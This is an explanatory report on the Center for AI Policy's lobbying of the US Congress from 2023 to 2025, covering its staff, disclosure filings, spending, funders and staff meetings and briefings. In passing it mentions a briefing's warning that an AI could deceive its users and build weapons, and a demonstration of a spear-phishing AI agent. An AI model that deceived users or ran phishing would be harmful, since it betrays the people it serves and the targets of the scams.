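# The Center for AI Policy's lobbying of the US Congress, 2023–2025

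## What was the Center for AI Policy, and how does a group like it lobby Congress?

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small nonprofit in Washington, DC, that lobbied the US Congress on artificial intelligence from 2023 to 2025. It wanted Congress to pass binding safety rules for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, cited three dangers: bioweapons, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and a gradual process in which people lose their say over important decisions. CAIP intended its proposals not to affect most AI products, which raised none of these concerns. The group had no connection with the Center for AI Safety, which had its own lobbying arm.

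CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may lobby without the limits placed on 501(c)(3) charities, which can lobby only as a minor part of their work and cannot back candidates for office. But donors to a 501(c)(4) get no tax deduction, and many foundations find it hard to give to one. Green-Lowe believed that no other group combined this status with a focus on Congress, a public call for mandatory rules on every American developer, and a national network of volunteers. Other groups, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, concentrated on more moderate bills.

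### Why Congress

Green-Lowe argued that only Congress could reliably overrule companies worth many billions of dollars and make a decision that would last for years. Congress very rarely repeals its own laws, whereas a president can cancel a predecessor's order, as happened to Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Congress can also override state laws and rewrite statutes on which courts have ruled. States face political pressure from Washington too. California's congressional delegation pressured Governor Gavin Newsom over SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that he vetoed in September 2024.

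CAIP's account of its own purpose shifted over time. In the post that introduced the group, CAIP said it wanted to use the energy of the moment to pass meaningful legislation in "this policy window", while building a coalition for later. By 2025 Green-Lowe was describing a longer-term plan. He thought Congress had been ready to listen in spring 2023, when prominent AI figures were issuing public warnings, but that the AI safety movement had wasted the chance because it had neither a concrete policy nor a network of advocates to push one. CAIP's job was to have both in place before the next chance, which he thought might follow years of grassroots organising but would more likely follow a disaster. His precedents were the PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, and the Dodd-Frank financial law, passed after the 2008 crash. By this reasoning, two years without a new law would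 not count as failure, which makes the strategy hard to judge from outside.

### The people

CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none with political experience. Its introductory post listed Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer, and named Lightspeed Grants and private donors as its first funders. CAIP described its aim at that stage as giving the government a "stop button for AI".

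The group made its first professional hires that winter. Soon afterwards, much of the volunteer team left, leaving it short-staffed again. One person who quit had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years, and had lost enthusiasm for the team and for advocacy as a job. Green-Lowe took over as director and continued writing the group's draft bill, reviewing other people's bills, hiring staff and, until October 2024, raising money. CAIP did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025. Green-Lowe estimated that it averaged the equivalent of about six full-time workers over its lifetime.

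Green-Lowe himself came from outside Capitol Hill. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010, represented injured and evicted people at small law firms, advised homeless shelters on federal regulations, and did some work as a data scientist. He hired for the experience that the founders had lacked:

- Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to John Mica, a Republican congressman from Florida, and then worked for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, where he dealt with self-driving vehicles. He later ran congressional affairs for a drone delivery company.
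- Kate Forscey had been senior technology adviser to Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley. She had also lobbied for the wireless infrastructure industry and worked on net neutrality and privacy at Public Knowledge, an advocacy group.
- Mark Reddish had been senior counsel and manager of governmental affairs at APCO International, a trade association for emergency call centres and first responders.

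Green-Lowe credited each of the three with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. Reddish must have gained his by dealing with Congress from outside, since his published biography lists no jobs in a congressional office. Waldrip and Forscey were former aides, one from each party. Kraus, a data science graduate who had done research for the Center for AI Safety, moved from operations to content. He founded the weekly newsletter and the podcast, and organised many of the events. Green-Lowe counted two lobbyists in spring 2025 to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

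On 7 May 2025 Green-Lowe published an appeal for funding on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who give to AI safety causes. CAIP had about $150,000 in cash, enough to keep its staff until the end of the month. The appeal did not raise enough, and Kraus told subscribers in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the newsletter's last issue, that the group was closing for lack of funding. According to its donation page, CAIP ended most active work in June 2025. It had laid off most of its staff and kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of important bills and for its volunteer network. A former research fellow published a longer post-mortem in September 2025.

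### The Congress it faced

Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end of that term dies. CAIP did most of its work during the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, with a narrow Republican majority in the House and a Democratic one in the Senate. Green-Lowe said this Congress was historically slow and unproductive because wars abroad, leadership fights, the budget and the presidential election had taken up its attention.

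Congress's main products on AI were two reports with no legal force. A bipartisan group of senators published a policy "roadmap" in May 2024, and a bipartisan House task force followed in December with 273 pages of findings and recommendations. In statements listed on its *Jason Green-Lowe* page, CAIP called the Senate document a "Roadmap to Nowhere" but commended the House report while asking for laws to follow. Three weeks after that commendation, CAIP was advertising an opinion article in *The Hill* on how Congress had "dropped the ball". Green-Lowe later complained that in the House report the words "existential" and "alignment" (the problem of making an AI system's goals match human ones) appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed such risks for lack of rigorous evidence.

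Congress did pass laws on issues related to AI in these years. Kraus listed defence programmes in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), faster permits for chip factories and nuclear plants, the law that threatened TikTok with a ban, and, in 2025, the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent. None of these required a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks. Several of the AI provisions passed inside the NDAA or a spending bill, which Congress has to pass every year, so a lobbyist with a small proposal has good reason to try to attach it to one of them.

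Committees in both chambers approved AI bills in summer and autumn 2024, and CAIP welcomed them. Bills that had not passed by January 2025 had to be reintroduced in the 119th Congress, where Republicans controlled both chambers, and Donald Trump was president again. That spring, CAIP rewrote its own draft bill to appeal to Republicans.

### Inside a congressional office

Members of Congress usually leave subjects like AI, at least initially, to a staffer who handles technology along with several unrelated areas, perhaps health care, energy and banking. Green-Lowe once estimated how much time such a staffer has for each AI proposal. He assumed the staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology and telecoms. Dividing those hours among some 20 topics, including AI, and then dividing AI's share among 25 competing proposals gives each proposal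 one hour a year. Allowing for interruptions, he put the real figure at 20 or 30 minutes. The inputs are guesses, and a few offices with a special interest in AI give it hours every week. For a typical office, though, the estimate explains why he didn't expect a research paper to have much effect unless someone went in person to explain it.

The staffers whom lobbyists meet are often not specialists. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* says the office produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Outsiders have since done much of the explaining, and most of those who talk to Congress about AI work for industry. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story from the months before the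 November 2024 election, cites a count of 460 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022. Lobbyists in the story describe their main work as teaching. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund thought this approach powerful because lobbyists don't ask anyone to support or oppose a bill. CAIP also taught staff, through panel discussions and social evenings, but it brought a bill to meetings as well.

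The value of a meeting depends on which staff attend. The most junior person on the legislative side of a member's office is usually the legislative correspondent, who answers letters from constituents, takes meetings that nobody else has time for, and can pass memos to senior staff. Almost any group can meet a correspondent because, as Green-Lowe admitted, an office finds it easier to humour an unwelcome visitor than to offend one. A legislative director runs the member's whole legislative programme and advises on which bills to sponsor or cosponsor. Committee counsels are lawyers who work for a committee's leaders, draft and negotiate the text of bills, and prepare the sessions at which the committee amends them and votes. Green-Lowe therefore cited repeat meetings with directors and counsels, more than the total number of meetings, as evidence that Congress took CAIP seriously.

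Senior staff also ask who else supports or opposes a proposal, because most offices want to back bills that have a chance of passing. Green-Lowe wrote that "What does group X think about your policy?" was among the most common questions his team heard. A lobbyist who can't answer it loses credibility, however good the policy is. CAIP therefore assigned part of its small staff to build ties with trade associations, record companies and student groups.

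### What the law makes lobbyists disclose

Almost everything above comes from CAIP's own people. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 created the public record that might be used to check it. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who works for pay, makes more than one "lobbying contact", and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for a client on lobbying over any three-month period. A contact can be a conversation, a letter or an email to a member of Congress or a member's staff, among other officials. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) also counts preparation towards the 20 per cent, including research meant for use in a meeting. The definition excludes unpaid volunteers, such as CAIP's first team.

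An organisation that employs such a person, known as an in-house lobbyist, files a single registration for itself. It must register within 45 days of hiring someone to make repeated contacts, or of a second contact by an employee who meets the time test, whichever comes first. Organisations are exempt if their spending on in-house lobbying stays within a quarterly limit, which was $14,000 from January 2021 and rose to $16,000 in January 2025, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. For outside firms, the limit applied to income from each client and rose from $3,000 to $3,500. Employing one full-time lobbyist on a Washington salary is enough to exceed the in-house limit.

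After registering, the organisation reports every quarter, about three weeks after the quarter ends. Each report gives:

- a good-faith estimate of spending on lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000, or a tick in a box for less than $5,000;
- the general subject areas and the specific issues, with bill numbers where there are any;
- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies contacted;
- the names of the lobbyists who were active.

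The spending estimate covers more than the salaries of the named lobbyists. If a researcher writes talking points for a meeting, the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate expect the estimate to include the cost of that time, even though the report doesn't name the researcher. The estimate normally excludes appeals to the public to write to their representatives, unless the organisation chooses to report under the broader definitions in tax law.

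Lobbyists do not have to say on the form which offices they met, so an entry for the Senate could mean one conversation with one aide or a hundred meetings with committee counsels. No one checks most of the entries when they come in. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examines a small sample each year and interviews the lobbyists concerned. The GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) drew on 101 reports from the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, which included CAIP's busiest months. Lobbyists could document an estimated 94 per cent of the money figures in reports of $5,000 or more. They could document lobbying the House in 82 per cent of the cases where they had listed it. The law does not require the GAO to check whether all the lobbying that took place was reported.

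## What do its lobbying disclosures show?

Three registrations in the federal lobbying database list Center for AI Policy, Inc. as the client. Green-Lowe registered as an individual, effective 14 July 2023, and Kraus did the same, effective 1 August. CAIP then registered as an employer of in-house lobbyists, effective 20 November, around the time of its first professional hires.

### The registrations

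The early registration dates are a little surprising, because volunteers don't have to register and Green-Lowe later described the whole launch team as volunteers. Either CAIP was paying him and Kraus within two months of its June launch, or they registered out of caution. An employer registers on behalf of its employees, so the separate registrations would also be consistent with the two having started as contractors.

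A registration's effective date can be earlier than its filing date, and indirect evidence suggests that Green-Lowe and Kraus reported their summer lobbying several months late. In both the House and Senate numbering, CAIP's identification number is lower than Kraus's, and Kraus's is lower than Green-Lowe's. If officials issue those numbers in order, both men filed after CAIP. Legis1, a website that summarises lobbying filings, dates CAIP's first disclosure to December 2023.

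ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists three filings by Kraus: a registration, a third-quarter report, and a termination. Another ProPublica page lists the same three types of filing, which must be Green-Lowe's because CAIP's in-house reports continued into 2025. ProPublica gives no dates for the terminations. Neither man seems to have filed an ordinary report after the third quarter, so both probably ended their personal registrations around the end of 2023, when CAIP took over the reporting.

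An outside firm also registered in 2023 for a client called the "Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy". ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists four lobbyists, including Mark Williams, a former chief of staff to two Republican congressmen. The firm reported for two quarters and then ended the engagement. The figures below exclude this client because its identity is unproven. The name and timing suggest it was CAIP, but nothing on ProPublica's page connects the two. The firm described its subject as "issues related to artificial intelligence and technology", without the language about catastrophic risk that CAIP used elsewhere, and a hired team of former congressional aides doesn't fit well with Green-Lowe's account of four inexperienced volunteers.

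### Spending by quarter

Legis1 gives exact sums for CAIP's two reports in 2025. For earlier periods it gives only two conflicting running totals, $531,720 and $483,720. Subtracting the two 2025 quarters from the higher total leaves $379,964 for the period through the end of 2024. If an unconfirmed figure of $281,964 for 2024 is correct, that would leave $98,000 for the last quarter of 2023.

| Period | Lobbying spending | Basis |
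|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | $98,000 | Inferred from the higher total |
| January–December 2024 | $281,964 | Unconfirmed, but consistent with the higher total |
| January–March 2025 | $77,591 | Legis1 |
| April–June 2025 | $74,165 | Legis1 |
| Total | $531,720 | Legis1 |

The lower total comes from Legis1's summary of the first quarter of 2025, but a missing second quarter doesn't explain the difference. The summary credits Forscey with filings worth $531,720, so the site's data must already have included the second quarter. The two totals also differ by only $48,000, which is less than CAIP spent in either 2025 quarter. A figure of $50,000 for late 2023, instead of $98,000, would account for the gap. CAIP may have amended its first report, since Legis1 counts nine filings alongside the lower total and eight alongside the higher. That is a guess, but it makes the 2023 figure the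 least certain in the table.

Legis1 also attributes five filings totaling $356,219 to Waldrip. If these were the last five quarterly reports, CAIP spent about $77,500 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024 and an average of $68,000 in each of the next three. In that case, its lobbying spending would have stayed almost flat while the group grew from five or fewer full-time employees to ten.

The new staff must have worked mainly on things other than lobbying. In May 2025 Green-Lowe put the group's running costs at $133,000 a month, or about $400,000 a quarter, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. CAIP therefore reported a little under a fifth of its costs as lobbying. Its researchers, fundraisers and organisers supported the lobbyists, but most of their time evidently didn't count as lobbying.

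The spending figures also did not indicate that CAIP was about to close. Spending fell by less than 5 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and Legis1 concluded from the filings that CAIP's consistent messaging and experienced team suggested "sustained engagement". CAIP had laid off most of its staff by the time that quarter's report was due in July.

### What CAIP said it was lobbying about

Kraus registered to "support legislation that mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". CAIP kept almost the same wording for the next two years, and Legis1 found it in seven of eight filings. CAIP listed its work under three of the form's general subject areas: the computer industry, consumer safety, and science and technology.

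The filings list few specific measures. Both men's 2023 filings list S.2691, the AI Labeling Act, a bill by Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, on disclosing the use of AI. According to Legis1, one of CAIP's in-house filings lists it too. Green-Lowe's filings add the "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" and describe it as proposed legislation. That overstates its status, because by Green-Lowe's later account the framework was a single page from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who never published a bill with the details.

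Green-Lowe's filings list both chambers of Congress, but ProPublica's page for Kraus shows only the House, although the one bill he named was in the Senate. By 2025 the in-house reports named Waldrip, Forscey and Green-Lowe as lobbyists. Reddish, whom Green-Lowe included in the government relations team, does not appear in Legis1's list. He may have spent too little time lobbying to meet the legal definition of a lobbyist.

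The wording is so general that an outsider can't tell which ideas CAIP was promoting in a given quarter. A meeting about its own draft bill, which would have let a government office block the release of a dangerous model, would look the same in the filings as a meeting about funding for voluntary standards. The wording also doesn't show that CAIP rewrote that draft for Republicans in spring 2025 or submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills. Those bills may not yet have had numbers, but the form has subject areas for defence and for the budget, and Legis1's summary of that quarter mentions neither.

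CAIP had a reason to leave bill numbers out of its disclosures. Green-Lowe declined to name the offices that had accepted his edits to their bills, because he thought that doing so would seriously breach Washington's norms. A bill number would have identified the sponsor. But he did not give this as the reason for the wording, and CAIP may have repeated the previous quarter's text because it was less work.

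AI lobbyists often described their work in general terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the more moderate group, described most of its work in the third quarter of 2024 as "issues related to the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", though it did name the spending bills it was working on.

The AI Policy Network was much more specific in the report it filed in April 2026. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* describes the network as a nonprofit that lobbies on extreme risks from uncontrolled superintelligence, so its subject is close to CAIP's. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) opens with similarly broad language but then names 14 bills, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and several measures on exports of advanced chips. Under the budget heading, it lists funding for research on AI alignment and for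 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A reader can look up each of those bills to see who sponsored it, which committee had it and what happened to it. The network didn't have to disclose whether it supported or opposed each bill, but readers could still compare its claims of influence with the bills' histories. They can't do that with most of CAIP's reports.

### How CAIP compared with other AI lobbies

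Green-Lowe put Meta's lobbying spending in 2024 at $24 million. If the 2024 figure in the table is right, that was about 85 times what CAIP spent. Meta also lobbies on matters other than AI, so the ratio exaggerates CAIP's disadvantage in AI lobbying.

AI developers are a closer comparison. The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* said that OpenAI's spending rose from $380,000 in 2023 to $1.13 million in 2024. The 2024 figure may be too low. Particle News' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* cites a count by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, in which OpenAI spent just under $3 million in 2025. The count put the rise from 2024 at roughly 70 per cent, which implies about $1.75 million for 2024. OpenAI therefore spent between four and just over six times as much as CAIP that year. Anthropic spent $720,000 in 2024,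 about two and a half times CAIP's figure, up from $280,000 in 2023, according to the Longterm Wiki, which cites OpenSecrets.

CAIP was also small compared with another nonprofit, Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose lobbying registration took effect in March 2024. In its filing with the U.S. Senate (2024) for July to September, that group reported $230,000 in expenses, about four-fifths of what CAIP seems to have spent all year. It named two lobbyists on the filing, one of them a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, so the two groups differed much more in spending than in number of lobbyists.

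The industry's spending kept growing after CAIP closed. Washington lobbyists received a record sum of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 people who had lobbied on AI at least once that year. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which started at about the same time as CAIP, spent $310,000 in 2025.

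In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, a record for each company (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Anthropic's spending in those three months was about three times the total in CAIP's table. It rose to nearly $2 million in the next quarter, and its lobbying covered AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity, among other subjects (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Since not all company money goes towards fighting safety rules, we cannot compare the two sides by adding up budgets. Meta remained far ahead of both developers, spending $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

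### The dispute over who funded CAIP

A nonprofit doesn't have to list its ordinary donors in its lobbying reports. Journalists began asking who CAIP's were soon after it registered.

By October 2023, POLITICO had already found that Open Philanthropy, a larger funder backed by Silicon Valley billionaires, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Fortune, 2023). Critics feared that this network would shift Congress's attention from more immediate rules on technology companies to long-term risks.

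In February 2024 POLITICO reported on CAIP and the Center for AI Safety. Summarising the story in *Trending*, Schonauer (2024) wrote that the two nonprofits, which had money from tech billionaires, were now lobbying Washington directly about the risk of human extinction. He added that many critics saw the effort as "a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition".

CAIP depended on wealthy donors from the technology world. Green-Lowe recalled that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a single half-hour video call. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors on grants, backed CAIP more than once, according to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, the former research fellow's post-mortem. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the funder in the fund's 2024 round. A commenter on Green-Lowe's funding appeal described Tallinn as an early investor in Anthropic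 and praised him for funding groups, including CAIP, that wanted to slow AI companies down.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not treat CAIP as a high priority for additional money, though. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) calculated how the fund's advisers would divide further donations. CAIP would receive nothing from an extra $5 million and $90,000 from an extra $10 million, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm would receive $140,000 and $290,000, respectively. Green-Lowe said he had approached eight funders without success, including Open Philanthropy, the subject of POLITICO's earlier story.

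CAIP's article on the lobbying surge amounts to an indirect answer to the smokescreen charge. CAIP welcomed industry's participation in the debate but accused Big Tech of trying to block every mandatory safeguard, and said that safety advocates had far less money. This doesn't address what CAIP's own donors wanted. CAIP's proposals are better evidence, because a group set up to head off regulation is unlikely to spend two years asking for more of it. CAIP asked for compulsory audits of frontier models, liability for catastrophic harm, and a government power to stop a release. These rules would have applied to Anthropic as well as its competitors.

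The claim about competition is harder to dismiss. Established companies can afford compulsory audits more easily than new ones, so strict rules could protect the leading developers even if nobody intended that. CAIP tried to limit the problem by applying its proposed rules only to the most advanced systems, which would have spared most start-ups, but not one trying to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

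The coverage may have hurt CAIP's fundraising. A government relations professional who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal thought that linking advocacy groups to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors, but did not know whether this had influenced any of CAIP's donors. Another commenter suspected that large funders often have investments in AI companies, or close ties to people who do, and so have a reason to avoid groups that might slow those companies down. This commenter wasn't confident that this explained CAIP's difficulties.

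Green-Lowe believed that press coverage eventually improved, and credited CAIP's patient work with journalists. He wrote that reporters had once portrayed AI safety advocacy as a naive or corrupt project of self-interested billionaires, but now treated the advocates as defenders of the public. The former research fellow made a similar claim, but added that someone who had reviewed his post offered another explanation, which was that reporters had realized industry had more influence over AI policy than safety groups did and had turned their attention to industry.

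## Whom did it meet on Capitol Hill, and what happened there?

By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and hosted 20 events, according to Green-Lowe. Nearly everything known about these meetings comes from people who took part in them or in similar ones.

### How a meeting went

CAIP's meetings usually lasted about 30 minutes, and its staff preferred to hold them in person. Green-Lowe described them only in general terms. Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, gives a fuller description of similar meetings held just before CAIP launched. It covers 50 to 70 meetings that Akash Wasil had with staffers in May and June 2023, while he worked for a different organization, the Center for AI Safety. Wasil introduced a number of the friendlier staffers to Thomas Larsen, who was setting CAIP up, and he later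 helped to draft CAIP's legislation.

Wasil got his meetings by sending a short email to staffers who handled technology. It said where he worked and that he was preparing a response to a federal request for comments on AI accountability. So many staffers replied that he doubted he could have done the same on any other subject. CAIP also met staffers at its panels and happy hours. It published opinion articles partly because Green-Lowe found that staffers who had read about the group were more likely to accept a meeting.

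Wasil began his meetings by asking whether the staffer had any questions about AI, though most wanted him to go first. He said that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI and outlined his ideas for regulation. Some staffers then asked about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. CAIP's lobbyists also explained the catastrophic risks and told staffers who else was working on them. They offered to introduce staffers to technical experts, companies that supported safety rules, and worried constituents.

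CAIP mainly asked for mandatory audits of frontier models, the core of its draft bill. It also asked offices to support more modest bills and offered comments on their own drafts. Many staffers had asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, which he did not. He concluded that people would have taken him more seriously if he had, and wished he had brought business cards and a one-page summary from the start (his response to the request for comments ran to more than 20 pages). From April 2024, CAIP had a complete bill to show people.

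Staffers usually asked what other groups thought, and sometimes asked pointedly which part of the public CAIP represented and whom it had consulted about its bill. Green-Lowe said CAIP had at times tried to manage without the organisers who worked on relationships with such groups, and that this had hurt it politically.

CAIP tried to return to its regular contacts about once a quarter. Once his response was finished, Wasil wrote to everyone he had met. He also sent a personal note after the best meetings. Only a minority of staffers later sent him questions, introduced him to colleagues or worked with him on proposals, but he thought these contacts accounted for most of what he achieved.

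### What staffers responded to

Green-Lowe found it "humbling and startling" how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks, or had never heard the argument made calmly and simply enough to consider it. Wasil had expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but most had no strong opinion and some were already worried. Many were glad that somebody else was thinking about the problem but didn't expect their own member to take it up. In about one office in ten, the staffer told him that the member was very interested and might introduce a bill or play a large part in someone else's. Wasil counted only about four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill.

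Green-Lowe wrote that when CAIP's staff talked about banning or pausing research on superintelligence, the result tended to be "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When they talked about mandatory security audits, congressional offices showed respectful interest, invited them back to meet more senior staff, and asked them to edit or endorse the offices' own AI bills. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce one, but he saw nothing CAIP could do to bring that about.

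This was Green-Lowe's impression from lobbying, and he didn't say how often his team had raised a ban. CAIP wasn't campaigning for one, so its lobbyists had presumably practised that pitch much less. Still, Wasil's experience suggests that staffers could listen to talk of extinction without ending the meeting. If both men were right, the proposed ban put staffers off more than the talk of extinction did. Wasil had usually mentioned loss of control and superintelligence only as part of a longer list of dangers, and later thought he should have emphasised them more.

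Staffers' politeness makes these reactions hard to interpret. Wasil pointed out that nobody in a congressional office would tell him he had wasted their time. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* who had tried policy work in Washington in 2018 was harsher, writing that "many staffers are hired for skill at pretending that they're listening". The commenter agreed with Wasil that the relationships mattered more than getting AI onto a staffer's list of a hundred priorities. The invitations to meet senior staff are better evidence in CAIP's favor than the respectful interest, because a staffer can be polite without taking up a superior's time.

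### Counting the 406 meetings

Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. CAIP held 406 meetings over the eight quarters from its launch to his appeal, or about 51 a quarter. That is far too few if each of the 535 members of Congress has one staffer responsible for AI policy, since meeting a bare majority of them would take 268 meetings a quarter, before any visits to committees.

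CAIP's meetings were less frequent at first than the average suggests. According to a post advertising a podcast interview, *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers*, Green-Lowe and Kraus had met more than 50 staffers by December 2023. If that meant about 50 meetings, CAIP held the other 350 or so between January 2024 and early May 2025, at about 65 a quarter. The former research fellow said that the vast majority of the meetings took place in CAIP's second year. Even if all 406 had, the average for that year would have been only about 100 a quarter.

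CAIP could therefore have met quarterly with a core of perhaps 50 to 100 offices, which would have been a sensible use of two lobbyists. If one office in ten had a keen member, as Wasil found, there were about 54 such offices in Congress, and 51 meetings a quarter would have covered nearly all of them. The true number of keen offices was probably lower, since the people in Wasil's sample were mostly those who had answered an email about AI.

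The total of some 350 meetings in 16 months is plausible. It works out to about five a week, shared between two lobbyists and a director who also lobbied. The Center for AI Policy listed an advocacy team of five in *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025*, a fundraising page, so others may have attended some of the meetings. Wasil held six to eight a week alone, though interest in AI was unusually high at the time and he had no long-standing contacts to keep up with.

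CAIP's reported lobbying spending works out to about $1,200 or $1,300 for each of the 406 meetings, depending on which of Legis1's two totals is used. The higher total covers a slightly different period from Green-Lowe's count of meetings, since it leaves out the summer of 2023 and runs to the end of June 2025, nearly two months after he published the count. The reported spending also covered lobbying work outside meetings, such as preparation, but it evidently left out most of the time of the organisers and researchers who helped CAIP's lobbyists get meetings and answer questions in them. The full cost of a meeting was therefore probably well above $1,300.

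Green-Lowe didn't break the 406 meetings down by party, chamber or seniority, or say how many different offices they covered or how many were repeat visits. The former research fellow said that CAIP had built relationships with both parties to reduce the risk of AI safety becoming a partisan cause. CAIP's filings show only that it lobbied both chambers. Green-Lowe said his team routinely had several meetings with legislative directors and committee counsels, whereas Wasil had mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, along with a few directors. CAIP's lobbyists had spent years in Washington and Wasil was new to policy work, so they plausibly reached more senior people, but outsiders can't tell how many of the 406 meetings were at that level.

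### Briefings on familiar subjects

CAIP also held eight briefings for congressional staff. The former research fellow said they reached more than 150 staffers, or about 19 per briefing. Green-Lowe moderated all six briefings listed in this table.

| Date | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2024 | Biden's executive order on AI | Bill Drexel (Center for a New American Security), Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Elise Phillips (Public Knowledge), Daniel Colson (AI Policy Institute) |
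| 13 February 2024 | Elections | Renée DiResta (Stanford Internet Observatory), Eric Heitzman (IOActive), Josh Goldstein (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), Richard Anthony (Public Citizen) |
| 23 April 2024 | Automation and jobs | Robin Hanson (George Mason University), Simon Johnson (MIT) |
| 26 June 2024 | Privacy | Ben Swartz (Federal Trade Commission), Brandon Pugh (R Street Institute), Maneesha Mithal (Wilson Sonsini), Mark MacCarthy (Georgetown University and Brookings) |
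| 10 September 2024 | Education | Michael Brickman (Cicero Institute), Bethany Abbate (Software and Information Industry Association), Punya Mishra (Arizona State University), Pati Ruiz (Digital Promise) |
| 25 March 2025 | Cybersecurity | Daniel Kroese (Palo Alto Networks), Krystal Jackson (Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity), Kyle Crichton (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), Fred Heiding (Harvard Kennedy School) |

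A seventh briefing, in November 2024, dealt with music, copyright and musicians' jobs. CAIP released a report on AI music, *Composing the Future* (2024), the same month. The eighth briefing was probably a July 2024 webinar on autonomous weapons, listed in the Center for AI Policy's *Events*.

The first briefing was the closest to CAIP's own agenda. *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) lists among its takeaways the danger that an AI designed to answer innocent questions could also build new weapons and deceive its users. CAIP suggested that lawmakers consider a threshold based on computing power, like the one in Biden's order, and argued that Congress needed to supplement the order with legislation.

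Most later panels started with problems that staffers were already working on. Speakers at the privacy briefing discussed the proposed American Privacy Rights Act (Center for AI Policy, *June 2024 Hill Briefing on AI and Privacy*, 2024). The two economists at the workforce briefing discussed earlier disruptions and ways to help workers adapt (Center for AI Policy, *April 2024 Hill Briefing on AI, Automation, & the Workforce*, 2024). The speakers listed for the education briefing included a professor at a teachers' college and the AI policy manager of a software trade association (Kraus, *September 2024 Hill Briefing on AI and Education*, 2024).

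Two of the briefings included live demonstrations. Center for AI Policy's *February 2024 House Briefing on AI & Elections* (2024) describes staff watching a deepfake at the start of the event. Center for AI Policy's *March 2025 Hill Briefing on AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a demonstration of an AI agent for spear phishing, the sending of scam messages tailored to their targets.

Green-Lowe said the main purpose of these panels was to meet staffers who would otherwise never have heard of CAIP. A staffer who handles education has much more reason to attend a panel on AI in schools than one on AI systems escaping human control. He also believed that looking closely at almost any use of AI would bring up some of its more threatening risks. That seems more likely for cybersecurity than for music. He didn't say how many attendees later agreed to a meeting, which would be the best measure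 of whether the method worked.

The panels also helped CAIP build ties with outside groups. The former research fellow said CAIP was forming relationships with organisations including the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the Recording Industry Association of America. A Palo Alto Networks vice president spoke at the cybersecurity briefing. Contacts like these helped lobbyists when a staffer asked what industry thought.

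CAIP's happy hours had much the same purpose as the panels. Staffers, AI researchers and other people in AI policy could talk there without an agenda, and CAIP's team could meet people from offices it had not yet visited. Green-Lowe said that about 3 per cent of the group's $1.6 million minimum annual budget went on hosting events, which is roughly $48,000 a year.

### The demonstration day

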